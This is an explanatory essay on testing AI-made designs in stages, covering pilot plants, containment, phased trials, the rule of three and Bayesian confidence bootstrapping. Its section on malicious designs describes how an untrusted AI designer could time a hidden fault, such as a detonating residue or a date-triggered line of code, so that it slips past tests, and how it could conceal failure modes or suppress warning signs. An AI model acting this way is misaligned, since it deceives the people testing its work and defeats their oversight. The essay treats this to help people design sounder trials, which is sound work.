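# Testing AI-Made Designs in Stages: How Pilot Plants, Phased Trials, Containment and Partial Releases Limit Harm, and Which Failures They Miss

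## What it means to check an AI's design by trying it out

Staged testing means trying a new design in steps, each exposing more people, machines or places than the last, and moving on only if the current step goes well. Drug companies give a compound to a few volunteers before giving it to hundreds of patients. Chemical firms run a process in a flask, then in a pilot plant, then in a factory. Software companies send an update to a small share of their users and watch for crashes before sending it to everyone. A design here is any specification that people could build, administer, release or run, whether it describes a molecule, a machine, a genome or a program.

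People developed these habits for designs made by other people, but AI systems now make designs too, and some have reached real trials. Insilico Medicine (2026) has taken rentosertib, a lung drug for which AI found the biological target and designed the molecule, into phase 3, the large, late stage of human testing. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) used AI to compose whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of them worked. *Risks of AI-driven product development and strategies for their mitigation* (Göpfert, Weinand and colleagues, 2025) reports that most software developers now use AI tools and that several studies suggest the resulting code is less secure.

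Testing has mostly not sped up along with design. Insilico's founder, Alex Zhavoronkov, says his company has taken 9 to 18 months to develop a drug candidate from scratch, after which "you're moving with the speed of traffic". *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Clinical Research News, 2026) calls the phase 3 trial "surprisingly traditional".

### Oracle AI

Suppose people build an AI far more capable than themselves and, because they do not trust it, let it only answer questions. It controls no machines and spends no money. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, call such a system an Oracle AI and examine ways of controlling it. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) points out that an oracle can influence the world only through the person who uses it. This arrangement is appealing because no proposal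 takes effect unless a person acts on it.

People consult an oracle, an AI restricted to answering questions, because they want to act on its answers. If the answer is a recipe for a drug and a company manufactures the drug, the oracle has affected the patients who take it about as much as if it had run the factory. The restriction moves the danger from the AI's actions to the things people build using its answers. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom for the point that isolation offers little guarantee when the AI's aims differ from those of its users. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued more bluntly in *Dreams of Friendliness* that a powerful optimizer that does not share human values is "a very scary thing" even if it only "wants to answer questions".

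The controls that researchers have proposed for oracles do not close this gap. Two of the controls in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* are to allow only yes-or-no answers and to reset the system after each question, so that it cannot manipulate its user over many conversations. Both address manipulation, but neither does much about a bad blueprint. A blueprint cannot fit into a single yes or no, so people who want one have to allow longer answers, and a reset comes too late if the answer already given is harmful.

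Real systems only partly fit the concept of an oracle. The closest current proposal is a "Scientist AI" from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, which would explain data and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. Göpfert and colleagues see a trend in the opposite direction, towards agents that carry out long chains of actions. Still, the systems that generate drugs and genomes resemble oracles in that their output is a structure or a string of letters. It harms nobody until someone makes the compound or orders the DNA, and testing happens before that step.

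### Reading a design and running it

The easiest way to check an AI's design is to read it. Göpfert and colleagues argue that engineers who understand a product well enough can rely on that understanding and need not trust the opaque system that produced it. Reading may be the only check needed for a steel bracket or a twenty-line program.

Inspection works less well when a design's behaviour depends on interactions that nobody can calculate. King and colleagues put their AI-generated genomes through several layers of software checks and kept 302 candidates. A standard quality tool rated more than 87% of these as high-quality or complete. The team built 285 and put them into bacteria, where 16 worked, or about 6%. Brian Hie, who led the project, told IFLScience that the sequences were already "fooling the first line of bioinformatic tools" at an early stage. These figures measure whether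 the genomes functioned, not whether they were safe, and the team had deliberately favoured designs unlike natural ones, which must have lowered the success rate. Even so, if expert software can pass a genome that does not function, a verdict of "safe" from the same kind of inspection deserves little weight.

Reviewers can also miss errors. Göpfert and colleagues expect that as AI systems improve and make fewer errors, people will oversee them less carefully and so be less likely to catch any particular error. Engineers tend to defer to computers, and language models can state falsehoods convincingly. People disagree about how far humans can check the work of an AI more capable than they are.

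A physical or live trial is a stronger check because it includes what the description left out, such as impure ingredients, worn parts, or a patient who takes three other medicines. It can reveal an interaction that nobody had thought of. Testing the real thing also adds risk, because someone has to make it first. An experimenter who doesn't realize that a recipe makes a toxic gas will produce the gas, which can't happen from reading the recipe alone.

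Trials can also miss harms, as Göpfert and colleagues show with the example of a rain jacket. An AI that considers only technical performance might coat the jacket with toxic "forever chemicals" because they repel water so well. Volunteers who wore it in the rain would report that it was excellent. The trial would miss the harm because it doesn't measure toxicity, and because the effects would take far longer to appear than an afternoon's walk. Göpfert and colleagues therefore call for both understanding and testing. They add that engineers will have to rely more on testing if AI-driven development weakens their understanding of their own technology.

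### Five ways to limit a trial

If a trial has to involve the real hazard, the people running it need a cap on harm, an upper limit on the damage the trial can do, which should hold even if the design is wrong. There are five common ways to get one, and an invented case helps distinguish them. In this case, an oracle proposes a new process for making a solvent, and a company wants to run it in forty large reactors on the edge of a town.

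The company could make the trial smaller by running the reaction in a one-litre flask. If the flask bursts, it may wreck a fume cupboard. What the chemists learn applies to a full-size tank only if the flask behaves like the tank in the respects that matter, a condition called similarity. This condition can fail without anyone noticing, for instance because a flask sheds heat much more easily than a large tank does.

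The company could instead expose fewer units, running one full-size reactor while the other thirty-nine stand idle. An exposed unit is one person, machine, batch or site that the trial could harm. Drug trials and gradual software releases both work this way. Testing at full size removes size as a source of error, but any fault can do its full damage to the unit being tested. Total harm stays low only if the damage doesn't spread to other units and becomes visible before the company switches on the rest.

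Containment means putting physical barriers and procedures around the hazard, here perhaps a blast wall and a sealed hall. A wall of known strength stops any explosion below that strength, even if the chemists were wrong about the reaction. The company could instead rely on distance and run the process in a desert, inside an exclusion zone kept clear of people. Someone then has to predict how far the harm could reach, and the safety of people outside the zone depends on that prediction.

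Last, the company could test with a harmless stand-in, pumping water through the pipes in place of the reacting chemicals. The engineers would find leaks and faulty valves this way, but they would learn nothing about the reaction. Every stand-in has this kind of limit, because whatever makes it harmless also makes it different from the real thing, and the test may miss failures that depend on that difference.

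In practice, people combine these methods as far as the subject allows. King and colleagues chose a well-studied virus as a "safe model", together with a strain of bacteria that does not cause disease, and tested small cultures. *How We Built the First AI-Generated Genomes* (2025), from the project's home institution, Arc Institute, adds that the work took place in dedicated safety cabinets and that the equipment never left the containment area. A drug developer has fewer options. Animals can serve as stand-ins early on, but a patient cannot be scaled down for a test, and a physical barrier does not protect the person who takes the drug. Once human trials begin, most of the protection comes from limiting the number of patients, keeping doses small and observing patients closely.

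### Three purposes of a trial

People run trials to find faults, limit the damage those faults do, and build enough confidence to go on. Because one trial can do all three, people can easily assume that a trial that has done one has also done the others.

Finding faults, limiting damage and building confidence call for different trials. Engineers who want to find faults in the solvent process should overheat it, feed it impure ingredients and cut the cooling to see what breaks. To limit damage, they should run it briefly, gently and in one place. To build confidence, they need many runs under ordinary working conditions, including uneventful ones. A short, gentle trial that ends without incident has done very well at limiting damage but gives hardly any grounds for confidence, although the people who ran it will probably feel reassured.

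Drug development has examples of each purpose. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that Verge Genomics used AI to identify a candidate for the nerve disease ALS, which failed to move beyond an early-stage trial. This disappointed the company, but it was a reasonable result for the trial, since a weak candidate was stopped before it reached hundreds more patients. The early trial of rentosertib mainly built confidence. It ran for 12 weeks with 71 patients, some of whom took a placebo. Carol Satler of Insilico Medicine said it "gave us the confidence to advance" to a trial that is to enrol 320 patients for 52 weeks. It is less clear how much confidence an early success deserves. Bilodeau notes that AI-made drugs have tended to do better than traditional ones in phase 1, the first stage in humans, but that this advantage may not last in later stages.

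Unlike the other two purposes, limiting damage can succeed even when nobody learns anything. If a hidden fault strikes while only 1% of computers have an update, the other 99% escape, even if the engineers were checking for the wrong problems. Between any two stages there is a gate, the decision to proceed, repeat or stop. Once a design has passed the last gate and reached everyone, this protection ends, and the only remaining benefit of the trial is what people learned and fixed.

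### Mistaken designs and malicious designs

A malicious design, unlike a mistaken one, does harm because a person or an AI system chose it for that purpose. Göpfert and colleagues describe how an outsider could poison a system's training data or slip instructions into its input, so that the resulting products contain a back door or favour one supplier. They also note that the system itself may be the source of harm, for example by concealing the ways in which a product can fail.

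Testers can treat an honest error as a matter of chance. Suppose the solvent process contains a mistake that makes one batch in fifty overheat, for unknown reasons. Engineers who run 200 test batches should expect about four to overheat, and if batches fail independently, the probability of seeing none is below 2%. This calculation is valid because the mistake is unconnected to the test, so the process overheats as often during testing as it will later, if the conditions are alike.

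Now suppose that the designer wants the factory to explode and knows that the engineers plan 200 test batches. It proposes a catalyst that slowly leaves a residue in the reactor, and the residue detonates at around the thousandth batch. All 200 tests will be clean, just as they would be for a sound process, so they can't distinguish the two. It would be wrong to apply the same formula and conclude that the process is probably safe, because the designer didn't leave the timing of the fault to chance.

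The thousandth batch is a trigger condition, a circumstance without which a fault stays inactive. Honest mistakes have triggers as well. For example, a summer trial will miss a valve fault that appears only in hard frost. A malicious designer, however, can deliberately choose a trigger that the trial won't include. Each method of limiting a trial makes it differ from real use in size, number of units, surroundings, location or material, and any such difference can serve as a trigger if the designer knows about it and can make the fault depend on it. In a program this may take one line of code that reads the date, but in a chemical process it would take a very good command of chemistry, so this worry grows with the ability of the AI.

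The two cases are less distinct than their definitions imply. If developers generate thousands of designs and keep those that pass a test, a disproportionate share of the designs they keep will have faults the test misses. The faults are then no longer independent of the test, even though nobody intended harm, so the simple calculation fails here too.

Malice therefore weakens a trial's ability to find faults and build confidence more than its ability to limit damage. A steel wall stops a deliberate explosion as well as an accidental one, if the wall is still there when the explosion happens. Göpfert and colleagues suggest that the system that generates a design should not validate it or alter the requirements, and that engineers should be suspicious of any feature that does not serve the stated objective, since it may have a harmful secondary function. Both precautions limit what a malicious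 designer can do, but they would not catch the catalyst, which has no superfluous part for an engineer to question.

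## The argument for testing in stages and its premises

The case for staged testing is short. If a design is bad, people will find out while it can hurt only a few of them, and they will stop before it reaches the rest. This is common sense and often right, but it depends on six premises:

1. Each stage has a cap on harm that holds whatever the design does.
2. A fault does in the test what it would do in full use.
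3. The harm shows, and someone notices it, before the next stage begins.
4. The people in charge then stop the next stage.
5. Testing does not add a danger greater than the one it removes.
6. The design does not behave differently because people are testing it.

The first premise usually rests on the number of people or sites in the test. A trial with ten patients can harm at most ten people if the harm can't spread to others. But a microbe released on one field can spread to the next, so the number of fields in the test doesn't limit the harm.

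The second premise can fail simply because a developer tests in a convenient way. A developer of self-driving cars can build up an impressive record by testing on easy roads, or by changing the software partway through, so that many of the miles were driven by a version that won't be sold. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, list both among the threats to a road-testing campaign. They also point out that testing on public roads is itself risky, which is the subject of the fifth premise.

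The third premise is that the latency of harm, the time between exposure and visible damage, is shorter than the gap between stages. For a new design, someone has to guess this latency. Someone also has to notice the damage, and in the rain-jacket trial nobody was checking for toxicity.

Whether a company stops after a bad result depends more on people than on the design. By the time it has to decide whether to move to the next stage, it has spent money and made promises, and it can easily blame one failure in a hundred on a bad batch.

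The sixth premise is similar to the second, but they need different remedies when they fail. If a trial is too gentle, engineers can make it harsher until it resembles full use. A harsher trial may not help if a malicious designer knows about it too.

### Five stages, worked through

Suppose a fault has a 1 in 100 chance of harming each unit, independently of the others. A company plans five stages that expose 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 new units, or 11,111 in all. It will stop after the first stage in which any unit is harmed. Assume for now that all six premises hold.

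Each unit escapes harm with probability 0.99, so *n* units all escape harm with probability 0.99ⁿ. A stage goes ahead only if every unit in the earlier stages has escaped harm. The expected number of units harmed in a stage is therefore the number of units in it, times 0.01, times the probability that the stage goes ahead.

| Stage | Units in the stage | Probability that it goes ahead | Expected number harmed |
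|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.01 |
| 2 | 10 | 99% | 0.10 |
| 3 | 100 | 89.5% | 0.90 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 32.8% | 3.28 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 0.0014% | 0.001 |
| Total | 11,111 | | about 4.3 |

If the company had exposed all 11,111 units at once, it would have expected to harm about 111 of them. Staging prevents roughly 96% of that expected harm.

The early stages catch very little. The fault gets through the first two unseen 90% of the time, so a team would probably see eleven clean units even with the fault present. The average of 4.3 combines two rather different outcomes. In 57% of cases the third stage exposes the fault, usually after it has harmed one or two units. In another 33%, the fault gets through the first three stages unseen and harms about ten units in the fourth.

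The expected number of units harmed depends little on how common the fault is. For a fault that harms 1 unit in 10, the same plan harms an expected 4.1 units, compared with 1,111 without stages. For a fault that harms 1 in 1,000, the figures are 4.3 and 11. Staging therefore prevents the most harm when the fault is common. Most of the remaining harm comes from the tenfold jumps, since a fault missed at one stage reaches ten times as many units at the next. Smaller steps would reduce this harm but take longer. Software companies use algorithms to choose the step sizes.

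If the third premise fails and everything else stays the same, the expected number harmed rises. It goes from 4.3 to about 43 if harm becomes visible only after the next stage has exposed its units. Most of the increase comes from the last stage, which now goes ahead 33% of the time because any harm from the fourth stage is not yet visible when the managers decide. If harm shows two stages late, the figure is about 101. If it shows only after the last stage, the managers see no harm at any of the four gates, and the figure is 111, the same as if the company had never divided the trial into stages.

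Waiting longer at each gate can reveal harms that take time to appear, but it can be very slow. If a harm takes five years to appear, waiting for it at each of four gates takes twenty years.

Failures of the other premises can lead to nearly as much harm. If managers see the harm and continue anyway, the expected number harmed is again 111. If the fault stays inactive until the final stage, by accident or by design, the first four stages cause no harm and the fifth harms about 100.

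### Why try things at all

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought it was self-defeating to demand proof that a design is safe before anyone tries it. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to *American Scientist* prompted by the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that people become safer by making errors and correcting them, so fewer trials leave more errors uncorrected. Proving that a design will do no harm is also extremely expensive, because someone has to rule out one hypothetical hazard after another. Not acting also carries risks, which fall on the people who needed the design.

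Wildavsky's book *Searching for Safety* (1988) contrasts anticipation, predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, recovering from dangers once they have appeared and learning from them. He thought resilience was usually the better strategy, though he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. In *Anticipation versus resilience*, he held that anticipation is better only if people know what will happen, when, how to respond and how much to do, and then do it. People will often be unable to meet these conditions for an AI's design. For example, a chemist who can't explain why an AI-designed catalyst works will struggle to list the ways it might fail.

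This is a good argument for trying things, but not for trying them in stages, because a company that exposed all 11,111 units at once would also learn a great deal, though it would cause 111 casualties. The preference for small steps comes from older writers discussed in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015). The philosopher Karl Popper wanted reformers to try changes in a limited part of society and learn from the mistakes. Charles Lindblom, a political scientist and economist, argued that people rarely know enough to plan on a large scale and do better with limited steps.

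David Collingridge, a later writer in the same tradition, described a dilemma that staging is meant to ease. While a technology is new, people can still change it but don't know what it will do. Once they know, they may depend on it too heavily to change it. If the bad effects appear during a small early stage, people learn about them while they can still easily withdraw the technology.

### The conditions for trial and error

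Morone and Woodhouse (1988), two political scientists who had worked for Lindblom, examined when his method can be trusted. Their book *Averting Catastrophe*, first published in 1986, looks at how the United States had handled toxic chemicals, nuclear power, recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced from one organism into another), damage to the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect. It concludes that trial and error works well only if the effects of an error are bearable and clear feedback arrives fairly promptly. Harm must therefore be capped, and faults must show up during the trial, early enough to act on.

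Slow feedback was less of an obstacle than they had expected. Persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took about 25 years to accumulate, yet pesticides became safer for most people, because the delay slowed learning without preventing it. This is only partly reassuring for staged testing, because late feedback helps people choose the next pesticide but, in the five-stage example, comes too late for the units already exposed.

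When the conditions are missing, Morone and Woodhouse advise people to create them. If an error could be severe, they should first protect against its consequences and then proceed by trial and error. If other causes could explain the outcome, they should run a controlled pilot. If feedback will be slow, they should pursue several alternatives at once. Pursuing alternatives in parallel saves time in finding a good design, but the harm from any one design still takes just as long to appear.

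The regulation of recombinant DNA research followed this advice most closely. In the mid-1970s the US National Institutes of Health prohibited six classes of experiment and required containment for the others. Researchers then simulated worst cases in the laboratory. As the results proved reassuring, the agency relaxed the rules until it had dropped all the prohibitions and most of the containment requirements. It could have tightened them if the results had been bad. Morone and Woodhouse acknowledge that this was the easiest of their five problems, because the hazard was easier to contain and test than the others. The method did well where its premises were easiest to satisfy, so this case doesn't show how well it would work elsewhere.

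Van de Poel turns similar ideas into sixteen conditions for introducing a technology with which people have little working experience. He adapted them from codes that govern experiments on people, such as the Nuremberg Code, to cover technologies whose risks may be unknown and may fall on whole communities. Several of the conditions closely match the premises of staged testing. People should first exhaust other reasonable ways of learning about the risks, then monitor the trial, contain the hazard as far as reasonably possible, and scale up deliberately, both to avoid large-scale harm and to learn more.

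Van de Poel also requires that those running a trial be both willing and able to stop it. A company may see the harm but prefer to continue, or it may want to stop but find that a hospital can no longer run without the product. A firm rule about when to stop addresses unwillingness but does little about such dependence. To keep stopping possible, he asks for a flexible trial that avoids locking people into the technology.

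Other conditions concern the people who bear the risk. They should be told about the trial, have some influence over it and be able to withdraw. Vulnerable people should be excluded or given extra protection, unless they stand to gain particularly from the technology. Any harm should be reversible or, if it isn't, compensated. The six premises include none of these conditions. Reducing expected casualties from 111 to 4.3 is an excellent result overall, but the people exposed first bear most of the remaining harm.

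Neither work helps much with the sixth premise. Morone and Woodhouse restrict themselves to unintentional harm, and none of van de Poel's sixteen conditions requires evidence that a technology behaves in the trial as it will afterwards. This is understandable, since a technology such as a pesticide can't change its behaviour in order to pass a test. But people who want to test an untrusted AI's designs can't assume that the older advice covers their case.

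### When the first error is intolerable

Trial and error depends on learning from errors, and some errors are too large to accept even once. Morone and Woodhouse raise this problem at the start of their book, noting that some trials affect the whole globe and some damage lasts for centuries. Wildavsky's resilience is of little use in such cases, because recovery requires enough surviving people and institutions to carry it out. Baum (2015), in *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, judged conventional risk analysis and resilience about equally suitable for such threats, which does not support a general preference for resilience against them.

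Researchers at Berkeley looked for organizations that manage without trial and error. Bourrier (2011), in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organizations Project*, recounts that they were struck by how well some hazardous operations performed, among them air traffic control and the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers. They rejected Wildavsky's view that trial and error is the best way to manage risk, because some organizations cannot be allowed even one serious failure. But Morone and Woodhouse regard air traffic control as an exception. In their view, people can avoid errors only where they have nearly complete information and there are few ways to go wrong. A new AI-made design is close to the opposite, with little information available and many ways to go wrong.

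The most direct reply to the objection is to make the first error smaller. This works if some version of the trial is small enough for its failure to be tolerable but still informative. Both conditions can be hard to meet, as they are for nuclear power. A realistic test of a reactor meltdown would require a large reactor in a very remote place, and even then it would cover only one of the many ways a meltdown can unfold. Engineers have tested parts of the problem instead. In 1985, at Idaho Falls, they deliberately let a small reactor lose its coolant to study what radioactive material it would release. Morone and Woodhouse judge such experiments very useful for answering particular questions but insufficient for assessing the overall risk.

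People sometimes succeed at something enormous on the first attempt. *On first critical tries in AI alignment* gives the example of the moon landing and attributes such successes to practice in lower-stakes settings that resemble the real one closely enough. It identifies the main worry about AI as the possibility that no such setting exists. The argument for testing in stages is therefore only as strong as its second premise, that the rehearsal resembles the real thing. When this premise holds, people can learn from the rehearsal instead of from a catastrophe. Otherwise, a successful rehearsal may make matters worse by encouraging people to go ahead.

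Near misses are another way to learn about a fault before it does damage. Koopman and Wagner want developers of self-driving cars to investigate every near miss without waiting for crashes to accumulate. Suppose that, in the five-stage plan, 1 unit in 10 shows a warning sign and a tenth of those units come to harm. If the company stops at the first warning sign, the expected number harmed falls from 4.3 to about 0.4. This works only if the fault gives warnings, and a malicious designer would try to prevent them.

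Koopman and Wagner also point out that testing alone can't settle whether self-driving cars are safe enough. Only large-scale use can, yet the uncertainty is a reason not to allow that use. They would let developers proceed if they can reasonably expect the cars to be safe, having engineered them carefully and tested them as much as is practicable, and if they monitor them closely afterwards. They warn against lowering the initial standard because updates are expected to fix the bugs. This compromise seems sensible for cars, because a crash usually harms a few people and engineers can correct the software before the next one. It would be reckless for a design whose first failure could kill a city's population.

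If no smaller trial will do for such a design, the remaining choice is not to build it. Morone and Woodhouse call prohibition the safest protection, but also the one that means giving up the most. In their examples, such as fossil fuels, much of the loss arose because people already relied on the technology. Nobody yet relies on a new AI-made design, so by refusing it we lose only the benefits it might have brought. Wildavsky would reply that those benefits can include saved lives, which is a fair objection when the design is for a cure.

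## What a run of clean results shows about rare failures

A company that tests a design in stages will often see no failures at first, and must then decide how much that shows about the risk of later ones. In the five-stage example, eleven clean units showed little. Reversing the calculation from that example gives a simple rule for interpreting any number of clean results.

### The rule of three

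Suppose each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that *n* trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large, a long clean run would be surprising, so a clean run counts against large values of *p*. Statisticians commonly rule out any value that would have given the clean run less than a 5% chance. The largest value they cannot rule out satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

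Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

If 20 people take a new drug and none has a serious reaction, the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious reactions is about 3/20, or 15%. (This approximation is rough for small trials, and the exact figure is 13.9%.) The trial therefore can't rule out that the drug seriously harms one patient in eight. With 3,000 people and no serious reactions, the bound falls to about 1 in 1,000. If a million people then take the drug, a rate just below that bound would still mean nearly 1,000 serious reactions.

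The rule means that a drug with a failure rate above 3/*n* would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. People easily misread this as a 95% probability that the drug's failure rate is below 3/*n*, but that probability also depends on how many dangerous drugs enter such trials, which the rule leaves out.

### Driverless cars and 275 million miles

The rule also implies that showing a failure rate is below *p* takes about 3/*p* trials without a failure. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains that they started from a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse takes 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving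 day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. When the report came out, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles, according to Paddock's remarks in Automotive Fleet.

By late 2026 the largest fleet had driven further than that. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June, up from the 220.6 million it had reported three months earlier. At about 4 million miles a week, it would have passed 275 million in early July and reached roughly 360 million by early December.

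This does not complete the demonstration, because the calculation requires that nobody died. A single death would raise the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Waymo's published comparison counts deaths together with serious injuries. Its figures imply about 3 crashes that caused either, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers.

Waymo's miles also differ from those used to calculate the human death rate. Its comparison leaves out freeways, which the national rate includes. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger. An empty car can kill a pedestrian, but it has no occupant who could die, while a human-driven car always has at least one.

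Measuring the rate of more common events takes far less driving. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, pointed out that crashes would need only about 1 million miles, a distance a hundred cars could together drive in a year. He argued that seat belts and airbags keep many crashes from becoming fatal, whoever is driving. This is a reasonable case for judging safety by crash rates, though they would mislead people about a car that crashed rarely but at high speed. The crash evidence in Waymo's favor is already strong. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the American road-safety institute IIHS, found a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles.

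### The limits of testing for very high reliability

Aircraft have to meet a much stricter standard. American and European regulators require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole life of an aircraft type. They translate this into a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. By the rule of three, showing this would take 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of nonstop flying by one aircraft.

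Butler and Finelli's *The infeasibility of quantifying the reliability of life-critical real-time software* and Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of ultra-high dependability for software-based systems*, both from 1993, explained why nobody could reach such a figure by testing software. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) summarizes the argument that engineers could not convincingly show that complex software was free of faults, and could not feasibly run enough tests to show that any remaining faults would cause failures rarely enough. A system could therefore be less reliable than required and still pass every feasible test.

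Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how likely a system with a clean record is to keep running without failure, for someone who had no prior opinion about it and so considered every failure rate equally plausible. If the system has run for *t* hours without failing, averaging over all the rates, weighted by how well each fits that record, gives a probability of *t*/(*t* + *s*) that it will run for another *s* hours without failing. A thousand clean hours therefore give only even odds of another thousand. A 99% chance of another thousand would require a record of 99,000 clean hours.

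Adding a safety monitor, a second system that watches the first and can take emergency action, does not solve this problem. Suppose a car's driving software makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor misses one dangerous error in 10,000. Multiplying the two rates to get one accident in 100 million hours is valid only if the two systems fail independently. They may not, because fog that causes the software's error may also make the monitor miss it. Bishop and colleagues note that nobody can estimate how well a monitor works separately from the car it protects. Engineers have to test the two together, which takes as long as before.

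Western aviation regulators have responded by accepting evidence of good development practice in place of statistical evidence about design faults. Britain's nuclear regulator also asks for independent checks, including statistical testing, though mostly for systems with less extreme targets.

### Using what people already know

The even-odds result assumes complete ignorance, but engineers usually know something about a system before they switch it on. Bayesian inference lets them combine this knowledge with the test record. They start with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and then shift probability towards the rates that fit the record best.

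Strigini (2025) supposes that 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident at most once in 10 million flights, but the other 10% have one in every 100 flights. A passenger on a new model then faces an accident risk of about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it from the chance that the model is a bad one. After 500 clean flights, the risk on the next flight is only about 7 in a million, because fewer than 1 in 100 bad models would have lasted that long. A short clean run is therefore strong evidence against a terrible design, even though it can't show that a design is excellent.

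The prior is hard to choose because few engineers can defend a probability for every possible failure rate, and a mathematically convenient choice may determine the answer before any testing. In conservative Bayesian inference, engineers state only what they can justify, such as 90% confidence that a car meets some target. The analyst then considers every prior consistent with that statement and uses the least reassuring result.

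Suppose engineers can justify 90% confidence that their cars are a hundred times safer than the earlier target of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In the worst case, the remaining 10% is the chance that the cars are only just worse than the target, since a clean record would quickly rule out anything much worse. The odds that the cars are the safer kind therefore start at 9 to 1. Cars that safe would almost certainly drive 69 million miles without a death, while cars just over the target would have only a 47% chance of doing so. A clean record of that length raises the odds to about 19 to 1, or 95% confidence.

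The reduction from 275 million miles to 69 million comes entirely from the prior confidence, so its source matters a great deal. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) suggests looking at similar systems that passed similar checks and finding what fraction turned out to be as safe as people thought.

### Confidence bootstrapping

Even 69 million miles is too far to drive before release. Bishop and colleagues propose a more modest approach, which they call bootstrapping. At the start, a company needs enough confidence that its vehicles will be safe for the next period of use, not for their whole working lives. If that period passes without an accident, the longer record can justify a larger amount of use in the next one.

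*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) applies the same reasoning to aircraft. The Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights, but testing before certification might provide about a thousand. That is too few to justify 62 million more, but together with good engineering evidence it may be enough to justify flying the first few aircraft delivered for six months.

A company that wants to run self-driving trucks in a mine might require 95% confidence that no design fault will cause an accident in the next period.

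The engineers need a prior, which is a defensible probability that the trucks have no dangerous design fault. If it is 90%, we would expect 900 of every 1,000 truck designs that looked equally good on paper to be sound and 100 to be faulty. The engineers don't have to know how often the faults would cause accidents.

The trucks then make 1,000 trips without an accident. All 900 sound designs would have done this, and so would some of the faulty ones. If the faults caused one accident in 100 trips, practically no faulty design would have lasted. If they caused one in 100,000, most faulty designs would have lasted, but they would probably get through the next few thousand trips too. After this clean record, an accident in the next 3,000 trips is most likely if the rate lies between these, at about one in 2,100 trips. At that rate, about 62 of the 100 faulty designs would have survived, leaving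 962 designs in all, and the probability that the trucks are sound would have risen only from 90% to about 94%.

All 900 sound designs and about 15 of the 62 faulty ones would complete another 3,000 trips. That is 915 out of 962, or 95%. The company can therefore allow 3,000 more trips, three times the clean record so far. If these also go well, its record will be 4,000 trips, which justifies another 12,000.

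In symbols, let *P* be the prior probability of a sound design, *x* the probability that a faulty one survives past use, and *k* the planned future use as a multiple of past use. The probability of no accident in that future use is

(*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*ᵏ⁺¹) / (*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*)

and the analyst takes the value of *x* that makes this smallest. Bishop and colleagues calculated how much prior confidence a company needs for various multiples. The last column translates each multiple into time for a company that adds vehicles to its fleet at a constant rate.

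| Further use, as a multiple of past use | Prior confidence needed for 95% | Further time, as a multiple of past time, in a steadily growing fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 82% | 0.41 |
| 3 | 90% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 92% | 1.45 |
| 10 | 93% | 2.3 |
| 100 | 95% | 9.05 |

If the company plans a hundred times as much use as in the past, it needs to be almost 95% confident before it starts, so the clean record adds very little. The method works best for moderate increases in use.

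The horizon is shorter when the fleet is growing. With a constant number of trucks, a clean year in this example justifies three more. If the company keeps adding trucks at a steady rate, total use grows with the square of time. It quadruples when the elapsed time doubles, so the clean year justifies only one more. Bishop and colleagues give an example with 92% prior confidence, in which five trial vehicles run for two years before production begins at ten a month. The horizon falls to 10 months. If production runs at three a month for the first year before rising to ten, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months.

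A growing fleet can also have more crashes in total but fewer per mile. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet expanded, although the rate per mile fell.

The 95% applies to only one period at a time. A company that keeps extending use takes a further risk at each gate, although in the truck example the total risk can't exceed the 10% prior chance of a fault. A single accident also invalidates the argument, since a fault-free design could not have caused one. Bishop and colleagues think a substantial probability of zero faults is plausible for simple vehicles in controlled places, but not for ordinary cars. For cars, they suggest replacing "no faults" with "a very low accident rate", which gives nearly the same answer over a short early period. Later, even an acceptably safe fleet will have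 accidents, which the current method can't account for.

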